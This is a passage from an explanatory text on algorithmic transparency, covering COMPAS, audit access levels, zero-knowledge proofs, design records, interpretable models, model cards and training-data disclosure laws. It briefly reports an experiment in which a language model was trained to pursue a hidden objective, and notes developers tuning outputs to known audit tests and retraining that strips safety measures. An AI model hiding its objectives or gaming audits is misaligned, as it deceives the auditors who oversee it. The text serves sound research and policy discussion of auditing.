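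Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, even the court could not determine how it used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The judges approved the use of gender without establishing which was true. They had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who had wanted to accept the brief, wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get".

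The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required written warnings to accompany the scores instead of ordering disclosure. Judges must be told, for example, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't reveal whether a particular score is too high or too low. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

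Seeing the formula would have helped Loomis less than the source code helps Civio. Civio can compare the code with the Spanish law that determines which households qualify, but no law determines what score Loomis should have received. To show that his score was wrong, his lawyers would also have needed records of how often people with similar scores reoffended. ProPublica did not have the formula, but it obtained data on 10,000 defendants in Florida and reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The formula could still have settled the question about gender at once.

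The secret method may also have had little value. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

### What auditors can check with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can see. With *black-box* access, auditors can submit inputs and observe the outputs. For example, they could enter the loan applicant's figures, change the missed payments from one to zero, and see the score rise from 5 to 12. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this access, because the outputs are concrete evidence of how the system being audited behaves.

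But auditors with black-box access can only find problems in the cases they try. Suppose the lender's network had a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, D − 60), and added 5 × h3 to the score. An applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 80 should score −65, but this unit would add 100. The lender would then approve the loan with a score of 35. An auditor who tested only debts of up to €60,000 would never see the unit's effect. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests in advance can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

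With *white-box* access, auditors can examine the weights and intermediate results and retrain the model. In this example, they would see the 60 and know where to test. Nobody could spot such a number among millions of weights, but auditors can also calculate gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. For the loan applicant, the gradients are +2 for income, −5 for debt and −10 for missed payments. A program can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, which is usually much more efficient than searching without them. Auditors can also try to work out what the intermediate results represent, although the methods for this are imperfect.

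*Outside-the-box* access covers information about how people developed and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. These records might show that the lender knew about the problem with large debts and used the network anyway. Casper and colleagues place source code in this category, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts it as part of white-box access. An audit report therefore needs to list exactly what the auditors saw.

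Casper and colleagues found that outside auditors of the leading AI systems had, as far as the public knew, received little more than black-box access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, later supported their argument for broader access. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. The experiment involved only one model, and it doesn't show how much the weights would have helped without the data.

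Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. An annex lets certification bodies examine the trained model and its parameters on similar terms.

### Proving that the lender applied the same rule to everyone

An auditor who has approved a network can't be sure that the lender will use that same network for the next applicant. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a solution based on cryptography. It would prove that a decision-maker chose a rule in advance and applied it consistently, without making the rule public. For the lender, it would work roughly like this:

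1. Before it decides any cases, the lender combines its weights and cut-off with a secret random number, calculates a short code from them, and publishes the code. This "commitment" reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later pass off different weights as the ones it used to calculate the code.
2. The lender makes a similar commitment to each applicant's figures.
3. With each decision, it sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. The applicant's computer can use this to confirm that the committed network produces this result from these figures, without learning the weights.
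4. If there is a dispute, a judge can order the lender to reveal the weights in private and check that they match the commitment.

If the lender had committed to the network that gives the applicant a 5, it could not secretly use the other network for a director's nephew with the same figures, because it could not produce a valid proof for a score of 10.6.

The proof would be just as valid if a clerk had recorded the missed payment by mistake, so applicants would still have to check their figures. It also wouldn't show that taking 10 points off for a missed payment is reasonable. The lender could prove some other facts about its rule, for example that it doesn't use race as an input, if someone specifies the requirement precisely. But a network can satisfy this requirement and still treat racial groups differently, because other inputs may be correlated with race.

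These proofs take far more computation than the decision itself, but they have become feasible for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove a complete run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A lender could accept that delay when deciding on a mortgage, but not when approving a card payment.

### Reasons to limit access

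People may use what they learn about a system to game it. An applicant who knew the loan formula could move €1,000 of debt into a relative's name the day before applying. This would raise the score to 10 without making the applicant any more likely to repay. If the applicant paid off the €1,000 instead, disclosure would have helped them as recourse is meant to. The danger depends on how easily people can change an input without changing what it stands for. Applicants can't easily remove a missed payment from a credit bureau's records, and BOSCO's criteria were already in the law, so its code gave applicants little to exploit. The danger is greater with fraud detection, where criminals can stay just below a known limit.

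Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection against gaming. If the lender's website displays scores, four queries are enough to work out the formula for people like the applicant. The applicant's own figures give a score of 5. Raising the income by €1,000 gives 7, raising the debt by €1,000 gives 0, and adding a missed payment gives −5. A lender that wants to prevent this has to limit queries or reveal less in each answer.

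Publishing weights can also expose personal data. The Tribunal Supremo noted that BOSCO's source code contained no data about applicants, but weights are derived from people's records. Seven weights fitted to thousands of loans preserve hardly anything about any one customer, but large networks can memorise individual examples. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from the language model GPT-2 just by querying it. A bank that has published its weights can't withdraw them if someone later finds a better way to extract such data.

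The security risks depend on what the lender discloses. The Spanish government mainly feared that attackers would reach the databases connected to BOSCO. Those connections belong to the surrounding software, so this argument hardly applies to a file of weights. But an attacker who has the weights can use gradients, as an auditor would, to find inputs that fool the network. Releasing the weights of a general-purpose language model also risks letting people retrain it to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures.

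Giving access only to auditors reduces all of these risks. The Tribunal Supremo suggested that the government could forbid Civio from passing on the code or using it for other purposes. Casper and colleagues describe stricter arrangements, in which auditors could run their analyses remotely on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. As in financial auditing, contracts could bind auditors to secrecy and the law could forbid conflicts of interest. Remote access doesn't fully protect the weights, because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct them.

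The disadvantage is that applicants have to trust the auditor, because they can't judge the lender's network from an announcement that it passed an audit. The auditor should at least publish which parts of the system they saw, which tests they ran, what they found and who paid them.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers, such as Moonshot AI, publish the weights of their models. Anyone with powerful enough computers can then test the model without the developer's permission, examine its intermediate results and retrain it. The downloaded copy also stays the same, so other people can repeat an experiment on it, whereas a company that offers a model only through a website can change it at any time.

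Developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data. Outsiders then can't rebuild the model, check whether its training data included the test questions, or trace a bias to the records that caused it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the data, but not always the data itself. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, met the definition, but Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download under Meta's licence, did not.

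Suppose a lender uses an openly released language model to assess bank statements. An expert working for a refused applicant could download the same model, but would also need the lender's instructions to it, the exact text it received, the cut-off for approval, and the new weights if the lender had retrained it. The developer doesn't have this information, so the applicant would have to get it from the lender.

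## Recording why the system was designed as it was

An expert with the program, the weights and the surrounding software could reproduce every score the lender's network gives. The expert still couldn't work out why the network predicts default rather than, for instance, the profit each customer will bring, or why the lender approves a score of 10 and refuses a 9. People made these choices before training began or after it ended, so the calculation doesn't contain the reasons. Training a network doesn't produce a record of purposes like the one in XPLAIN, so the people who made the choices have to write down their reasons.

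### The choices a record has to defend

For the loan network, the lender would have to give reasons for at least these choices:

- the target, which is the outcome the network learns to predict ("default" could mean one late payment or a loan the lender had to write off)
- the inputs, including why it counts missed payments, how many years back it looks, and why it left out facts such as the applicant's postcode
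- the threshold of 10
- the errors it accepts, meaning how many people who would have repaid it is willing to refuse to avoid one default
- the groups of customers for which it compared those errors
- the use of a neural network instead of a model that people can read

The threshold determines which errors the lender accepts. Suppose the lender's risk manager tried three thresholds on 1,000 past customers, of whom 900 had repaid and 100 had defaulted. The manager assumed that the lender earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €6,000 on each default.

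| Threshold | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Refused, but would have repaid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 50 | 50 | €550,000 |
| 10 | 770 | 30 | 160 | €560,000 |
| 15 | 600 | 15 | 315 | €495,000 |

The manager chose a threshold of 10 because it made the most money. Compared with a threshold of 5, it brings in an extra €10,000 and avoids 20 defaults, but the lender turns away 110 people who would have repaid. The applicant, who scored exactly 5, is one of the people the lender refuses only because of this choice, 85% of whom would have repaid.

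The result also depends on the estimate that a default costs €6,000. If a default costs €5,000 instead, the lender earns €600,000 with a threshold of 5 and only €590,000 with a threshold of 10, so it should have approved the applicant even by its own standard. A regulator can question the €6,000 estimate only if someone recorded it.

The manager should also have checked who the 160 wrongly refused customers were. Suppose 200 of the 900 reliable customers were under 30, and 70 of those 200 fell below the threshold. The lender would then wrongly refuse 35% of reliable young customers and 13% of older ones, a difference nobody could see from the overall rate of 18%.

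### Health costs in place of health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) write in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that the choice of target is perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. At the hospital in the study, the algorithm automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It didn't use race as an input, but at that score black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

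The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score later cost roughly the same. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, discrimination and distrust of the health system as reasons. Accurate cost predictions therefore ranked black patients below white patients who were equally ill. In a simulation that removed this gap in ranking, the black share of the patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

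Explaining one patient's score would not have revealed the fault. A patient might have learned that low spending in the previous year had lowered the score, which would be true and sound harmless. The researchers found the problem because they knew the target and could compare the scores with the patients' health.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost.

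The developer had defensible reasons for predicting costs. The care programmes were partly intended to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to measure the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms. If the developer had published those reasons, a reader who knew about unequal access to care could have objected before hospitals relied on the scores. After the researchers contacted the developer, it confirmed their result on 3.7 million patients. A new prediction target that combined costs with health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

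Developers face this problem whenever they can't directly measure what they care about. Huang and Grote give the example of using a school's past results to predict an individual student's grades. The lender could make a similar mistake if it wants to know who can afford a loan but trains the network on who paid on time. Some people pay on time by going without heating.

### Whether to use a neural network at all

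In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per input. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients.

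The warning came from a less accurate model made up of readable rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how the model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had often sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment.

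The team could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, for example by removing that input, but they were more worried about what else it had learned. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the network might have associated pregnancy with a lower risk from pneumonia. The project chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

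Caruana and colleagues later tried a more accurate kind of readable model, a generalised additive model, on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Such a model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values. The version they used also has charts for a few pairs of inputs. The lender's network is this kind of model, because its score is the sum of one chart for income and debt (2 × h1) and another for debt and missed payments (−h2). On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model closed most of the gap.

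The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could see the curve and redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered its predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma, but they could miss a false pattern that fits their expectations, even in a readable model.

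Rudin (2018) argues from cases like this, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model could replace it. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant, and if staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error.

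Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful facts, like those on a loan form. On data from Florida, a three-rule model performed about as well as COMPAS. The three-rule model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes did no better than readable models on FICO's data, and an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes.

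Rudin suspects that the Rashomon effect explains such results, because a large collection of similarly accurate models is likely to include a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but doesn't guarantee that there is one. Finding one can also take a lot of computation, because a program has to search a vast number of possible rule lists for one that is both short and accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, and those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

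Newer evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small but not always zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. If the task were predicting default, the black box would correctly rank 17 more of every 1,000 pairs containing one defaulter and one reliable customer. The neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), which was designed to be readable, matched a leading black-box method on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three.

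The best black boxes have also improved. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on data arranged like a spreadsheet, particularly when there is little of it. But large pretrained networks lead the ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which covers 51 such datasets. The top network is rated 400 points above the best version of LightGBM, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. On the usual reading of such ratings, it should win on about ten datasets out of eleven. The rating reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, which a lender also needs to know.

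Complex models have the clearest advantage when the real relationship between inputs and outcome is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021). Nubank's nuFormer fits this description because it learns from the raw transactions of millions of customers. A lender with three inputs and a few thousand past loans has a much weaker case for using a neural network.

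Rudin considers two possible laws. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Under the stricter law, a lender could argue that any gain in accuracy, however small, entitles it to use a neural network. Under the weaker law, the lender would at least have to disclose how small the gain is, and it can include this comparison in its design record even if no law requires it. The readable model used in the comparison should be one that someone has seriously tried to make accurate. Rudin objects to comparisons between the latest neural network and a decision tree method from 1984.

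### Publishing the goals and the evidence

A model that everyone can read may still pursue a bad goal. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that organisations publish what the public needs to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified:

- the goals and moral constraints, and why they are worth pursuing
- how the designers translated them into something a computer can measure
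- how well the system achieves them, and on what data the designers tested this
- proof that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone

Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The company that sells the system might disclose that it treats turning away an innocent fan and letting in a terrorist as equally bad. Security experts could then object that letting in a terrorist is far worse. Loi and colleagues don't expect the company to have an unanswerable defence, only to state its assumptions so that others can challenge them. The lender could likewise disclose its estimate of €6,000 per default.

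They reject explanations of individual decisions as a substitute, because these assume that the lender is entitled to judge people by the inputs it uses. Such explanations can even mislead. If an applicant learns that the decision would have been different for someone of another race, this sounds like discrimination, but the designers may have included race to make error rates more equal between groups.

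Loi and colleagues also argue that if the design is justified and the lender applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including mistaken ones. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they generally work, not by each result. On this view, the reliable customers whom the lender refuses suffer no injustice, because no lender can predict perfectly. But the argument can't excuse a refusal caused by a clerk's error, which the lender could have avoided. It also depends heavily on the design being justified. An applicant could accept that errors are inevitable and still object to a threshold that turns away 110 reliable people for an extra €10,000.

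Consistency is harder to maintain when the lender retrains its network. If new weights replace the old ones in March, two applicants with the same figures may get different decisions in February and April. Loi and colleagues want organisations to announce such changes in high-stakes systems and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

### Model cards, registers and other records in use

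Several kinds of document already contain part of this information. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short reports that accompany a model. Datasheets do the same for a dataset. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and national governments, including the Dutch and British ones, followed. Companies that build general-purpose language models publish system cards, which contain the results of their safety tests, and behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

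| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | Usually anyone | Intended uses, test results (ideally for separate groups), known limits |
| Public register | The public body that uses the system | Anyone | Purpose, data, human oversight, and in the UK also the alternatives considered |
| AI Act technical documentation | The provider of a high-risk system | Mainly the authorities | What the system optimises for, key design choices and the reasons for them, trade-offs |
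| Behaviour specification | The developer of a language model | Anyone | How the model should behave, and sometimes why |
| System card | The developer of a language model | Anyone | Tests of abilities and risks, and safeguards |

The AI Act's technical documentation comes closest to a full design record. Providers must prepare it before they put a system on the market and keep it up to date. For credit scoring systems, this is one of the duties postponed to December 2027. A refused applicant has no right to see the documentation, but a smaller set of facts, including the system's purpose, will go into an EU database that is mostly public.

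A model card can be useful to a lender that buys a model, but the seller can't explain why the lender chose its threshold. Similarly, if the lender uses a language model to read bank statements, the model's behaviour specification and system card may describe how it should treat users and how it performed in tests, but not why the lender trusts it with that task.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a model card to individual explanations. In the paper's example, a refused applicant receives a card with advice to save a certain amount and a warning that the advice may fail if their job or number of dependants changes. The provider, rather than the applicant, therefore has to work out what people can safely conclude from the explanation.

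### How complete the records are

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for most downloads. Roughly three-quarters of the cards described how the model was trained, but fewer than a fifth had a section on limitations or on evaluation, which readers need to judge whether to use a model. Many of these models were hobby or research projects, so the figures may understate how well commercial credit-scoring models are documented.

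Large companies also leave gaps. A group led by Stanford researchers scores leading developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the group had made its criteria stricter.

The UK made entries in its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a committee of MPs found that departments had published only 33 entries by January 2025. A department with no entry may therefore still use algorithms. An auditor can compare a register with purchase contracts to find systems that nobody entered.

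A document with every section filled in may still explain little. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) discuss the worry that people who complete an ethics checklist will assume they have met its requirements. Their training course requires designers to explain which requirements they put first and why they accept the resulting trade-offs. The lender's record could pass a box-ticking review with the entry "threshold: 10, set by management". A reviewer should ask which other thresholds management considered and what trade-offs each involved.

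Published intentions also need testing against behaviour. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve language models many requests in which two principles conflicted, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. They found more than 70,000 cases where the models' responses differed substantially, and traced some of the disagreement to contradictions and ambiguities in the published specifications. The lender's record could have the same weakness if the lender promised both to approve every reliable customer and to keep defaults below 3%, without explaining which goal comes first.

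### Telling a record made at the time from a later one

After a complaint, a lender has a motive to invent better reasons than it had. Even honest staff may remember the decision as more careful than it was. The date on the document proves little, because anyone can type a date. Programmers' version histories are better evidence, but whoever controls the files can usually rewrite them. A copy the lender gave to an auditor before launch is much harder to fake. The lender could also publish a commitment to the document, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for weights, which would expose any later change.

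Without proof of when a record was written, a reviewer can check it for knowledge that nobody had at the time. A record written in January can't rely on defaults from June. The reviewer can also look for disagreements, disappointing results and rejected options, since people who write a justification afterwards tend to remember only the reasons for what they did. Finding these is weaker evidence that the record is authentic, because a careful forger could add a few doubts.

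The reviewer can also check whether the stated reason leads to the decision. Suppose the lender claims that it chose 10 to maximise profit, and its record lists the loss from a default as €5,000. The reviewer can redo the calculation with the data available at the time and find that 5 would have earned more. Either the manager made a mistake or profit wasn't the real reason, and the minutes and emails from that month may show which.

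Developers sometimes publish records late without trying to deceive anyone. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google may well have run the tests before the release, but people who used the model in the meantime couldn't see the results.

A lender that kept no record should say so and put today's date on its reconstruction. It can still compare the network with a readable model, recalculate the threshold and check the error rates for each group. The results could justify using the network from now on or show that the lender should stop, but they wouldn't show that anyone had considered these questions before the lender refused the applicant.

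## Disclosing the training data

A design record can show why the lender decided to count missed payments, but not why its network takes up to 10 points off for each one. In an expert system, the person who wrote the rule could explain the number. The network learned it from training data, so someone who wants to know where the 10 came from has to look at the records of past customers.

MYCIN depended much less on records than the network does, because a doctor who had treated only a few unusual patients could still write a sensible rule from textbooks and conversations with colleagues. The network learns only from the records. If the lender's staff used to give some customers extra time to pay and others none, the records will show more defaults among those given none, and the network will learn to score people like them lower.

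### What an outsider can check

A developer can disclose training data by describing it, listing its sources, letting people search it, or releasing it. The table shows what an outsider could learn from each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Bias | Errors | Lawful origin | Test questions seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Gaps the developer admits to | Faults the developer knows about | The permission the developer relies on | The developer's own assurance |
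| List of sources | Likely gaps, judging by the sources | Known faults of a named dataset | Whether a website or database is on the list | Whether a listed source contains the test |
| Search tool | How often a group or term appears | Whether a particular record is right | Whether a particular work is included | Whether the exact wording appears |
| The data | Outcomes for each group | Duplicates, impossible values, wrong labels | Every work and record, but not the licence or consent behind it | Exact and reworded copies |

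The last column matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers. Similarly, if the lender measured the network's accuracy on customers who were also in the training data, the result is a poor guide to how accurate the network will be for new applicants.

Meta stated that it trained its first Llama model partly on Books3, a collection of pirated books, but authors couldn't tell from this whether their own books were in it. In 2023, the journalist Alex Reisner identified about 183,000 of the books and published a search tool where anyone could look up an author's name.

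Publishing the training data itself, and not just a description of it, lets outsiders find faults that the developer didn't know about and so couldn't have described. LAION-5B is a public list of almost six billion links to images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. LAION, which hadn't known about them, withdrew the list and later published a cleaned version.

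### A datasheet for the loan network

The best-known form of description is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It consists of more than fifty questions about why someone created a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others may use it for. The lender might answer some of them like this:

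- *For what purpose did someone create the dataset?* To send bills and pursue late payers. Nobody planned to train a network on it.
- *Is it complete or a sample?* It covers the 5,000 loans granted from 2019 to 2023, out of 8,000 applications.
- *Is any information missing, and why?* One branch didn't buy credit bureau reports before 2021, so it left the field for missed payments blank.
- *Did anyone clean or change the data?* Yes, a programmer replaced the blanks with zeros.
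- *Does the period of collection matter?* During the pandemic, many customers could pause their payments without this counting as a missed payment.
- *Did the people concerned know?* They agreed to a credit check. Nobody told them about training.

These answers suggest that the weights may be wrong. Some of the branch's customers who defaulted had probably missed payments earlier, but the data shows them with a clean record. The network will therefore tend to underestimate how much a missed payment matters. An auditor who reads the datasheet would know to retrain the network without that branch and compare the scores.

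Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers to a datasheet's questions, since one purpose of the questions is to make the creators think before they collect anything. They also say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. An auditor still has to compare the datasheet with at least a sample of the records.

Poor documentation can mislead researchers who use a dataset. Many methods have been tested on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loans that a German bank granted in the 1970s. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping found that the usual guide to its codes was wrong. One code that researchers had read as "female" also covered single men, so studies of whether a model treated women fairly had been comparing the wrong groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) supplied a datasheet for German Credit and two other popular datasets. Writing one for every dataset in the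 field would have taken too much work, so the others got a shorter "data brief".

### The people the lender refused

The 3,000 refused applications are the most serious gap in the lender's datasheet. Nobody knows whether these applicants would have repaid, because they did not receive the loans.

Suppose that 100 of the 8,000 applicants had missed two payments. A loan officer approved only the 20 whose employers vouched for them, and 2 of the 20 defaulted. If 32 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the group's true default rate is 34%, but the records show 10%. A network trained on these records would rate two missed payments as a fairly low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. The lender would then start approving applicants with two missed payments even when no employer had vouched for them.

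The lender finds out when it approves someone who defaults, but nothing in its records shows that a person it refused would have repaid. Refused applicants, including the one with the score of 5, will also be missing from the data when the lender retrains the network. The risk manager's comparison of thresholds has the same gap, since all 1,000 past customers in it were people the lender had approved.

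The lender can fill the gap in several ways, all imperfect. It can ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only people whom another lender accepted. It can assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same figures. In the example this assumption is false, because the officer knew something that the figures don't show. The most reliable method is to approve a few refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. If the lender did this for 50 people and 15 defaulted, it would lose €55,000, assuming it earns €1,000 per repaid loan and loses €6,000 per default. Some lenders may accept this loss to learn whom they refuse by mistake. Those that don't should at least disclose how many applicants they refused and what they assumed about them.

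### The EU's public summaries

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must choose one of three very broad size ranges for each type of content, name large public datasets, and describe any data from users or from other AI models. Large companies must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them, and small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

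The Commission doesn't require developers to list individual works. It asks for little detail about licensed data because the owners already know about the contract. It recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a domain that isn't on the list. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

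The first summaries varied widely. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the five they could find by 12 January 2026, none of which was for a leading commercial chatbot. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form and can't show whether the answers are true.

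More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August. The lab's page *GPAI Training Transparency* later reported 80, with 46 models still lacking one.

A published summary may still omit what the Commission asked for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The form asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't tell from this whether OpenAI used its articles. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all of it together.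 That ambiguity may excuse a list of the wrong length, but it hardly excuses leaving the list out.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer paid for them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them, though the law requires only a "high-level summary".

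OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words and names no dataset. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics one by one but describes its sources only as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

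Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, before the law took effect. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law still applies.

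California's best defence of the law is that a rival could learn almost nothing from a summary as brief as OpenAI's, which makes xAI's claim about trade secrets look weak. But the public can't learn much from such a summary either. If the courts read the twelve topics as requiring real detail, the summaries would be more useful to the public, but xAI's objection would also be stronger.

Outsiders can sometimes spot a doubtful disclosure by checking it against other information. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra says that the collection period for crawled data starts in about March 2013. OpenAI didn't exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to pages from an older archive, but the company doesn't explain the date. A number can also be implausible on its own. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed that it had trained on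 just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge called it "rather fanciful" that there were no others.

Neither law covers the lender's network, which is not general-purpose or generative. Once the AI Act's technical documentation for credit scoring becomes compulsory, it will have to describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

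### How much the leading developers disclose

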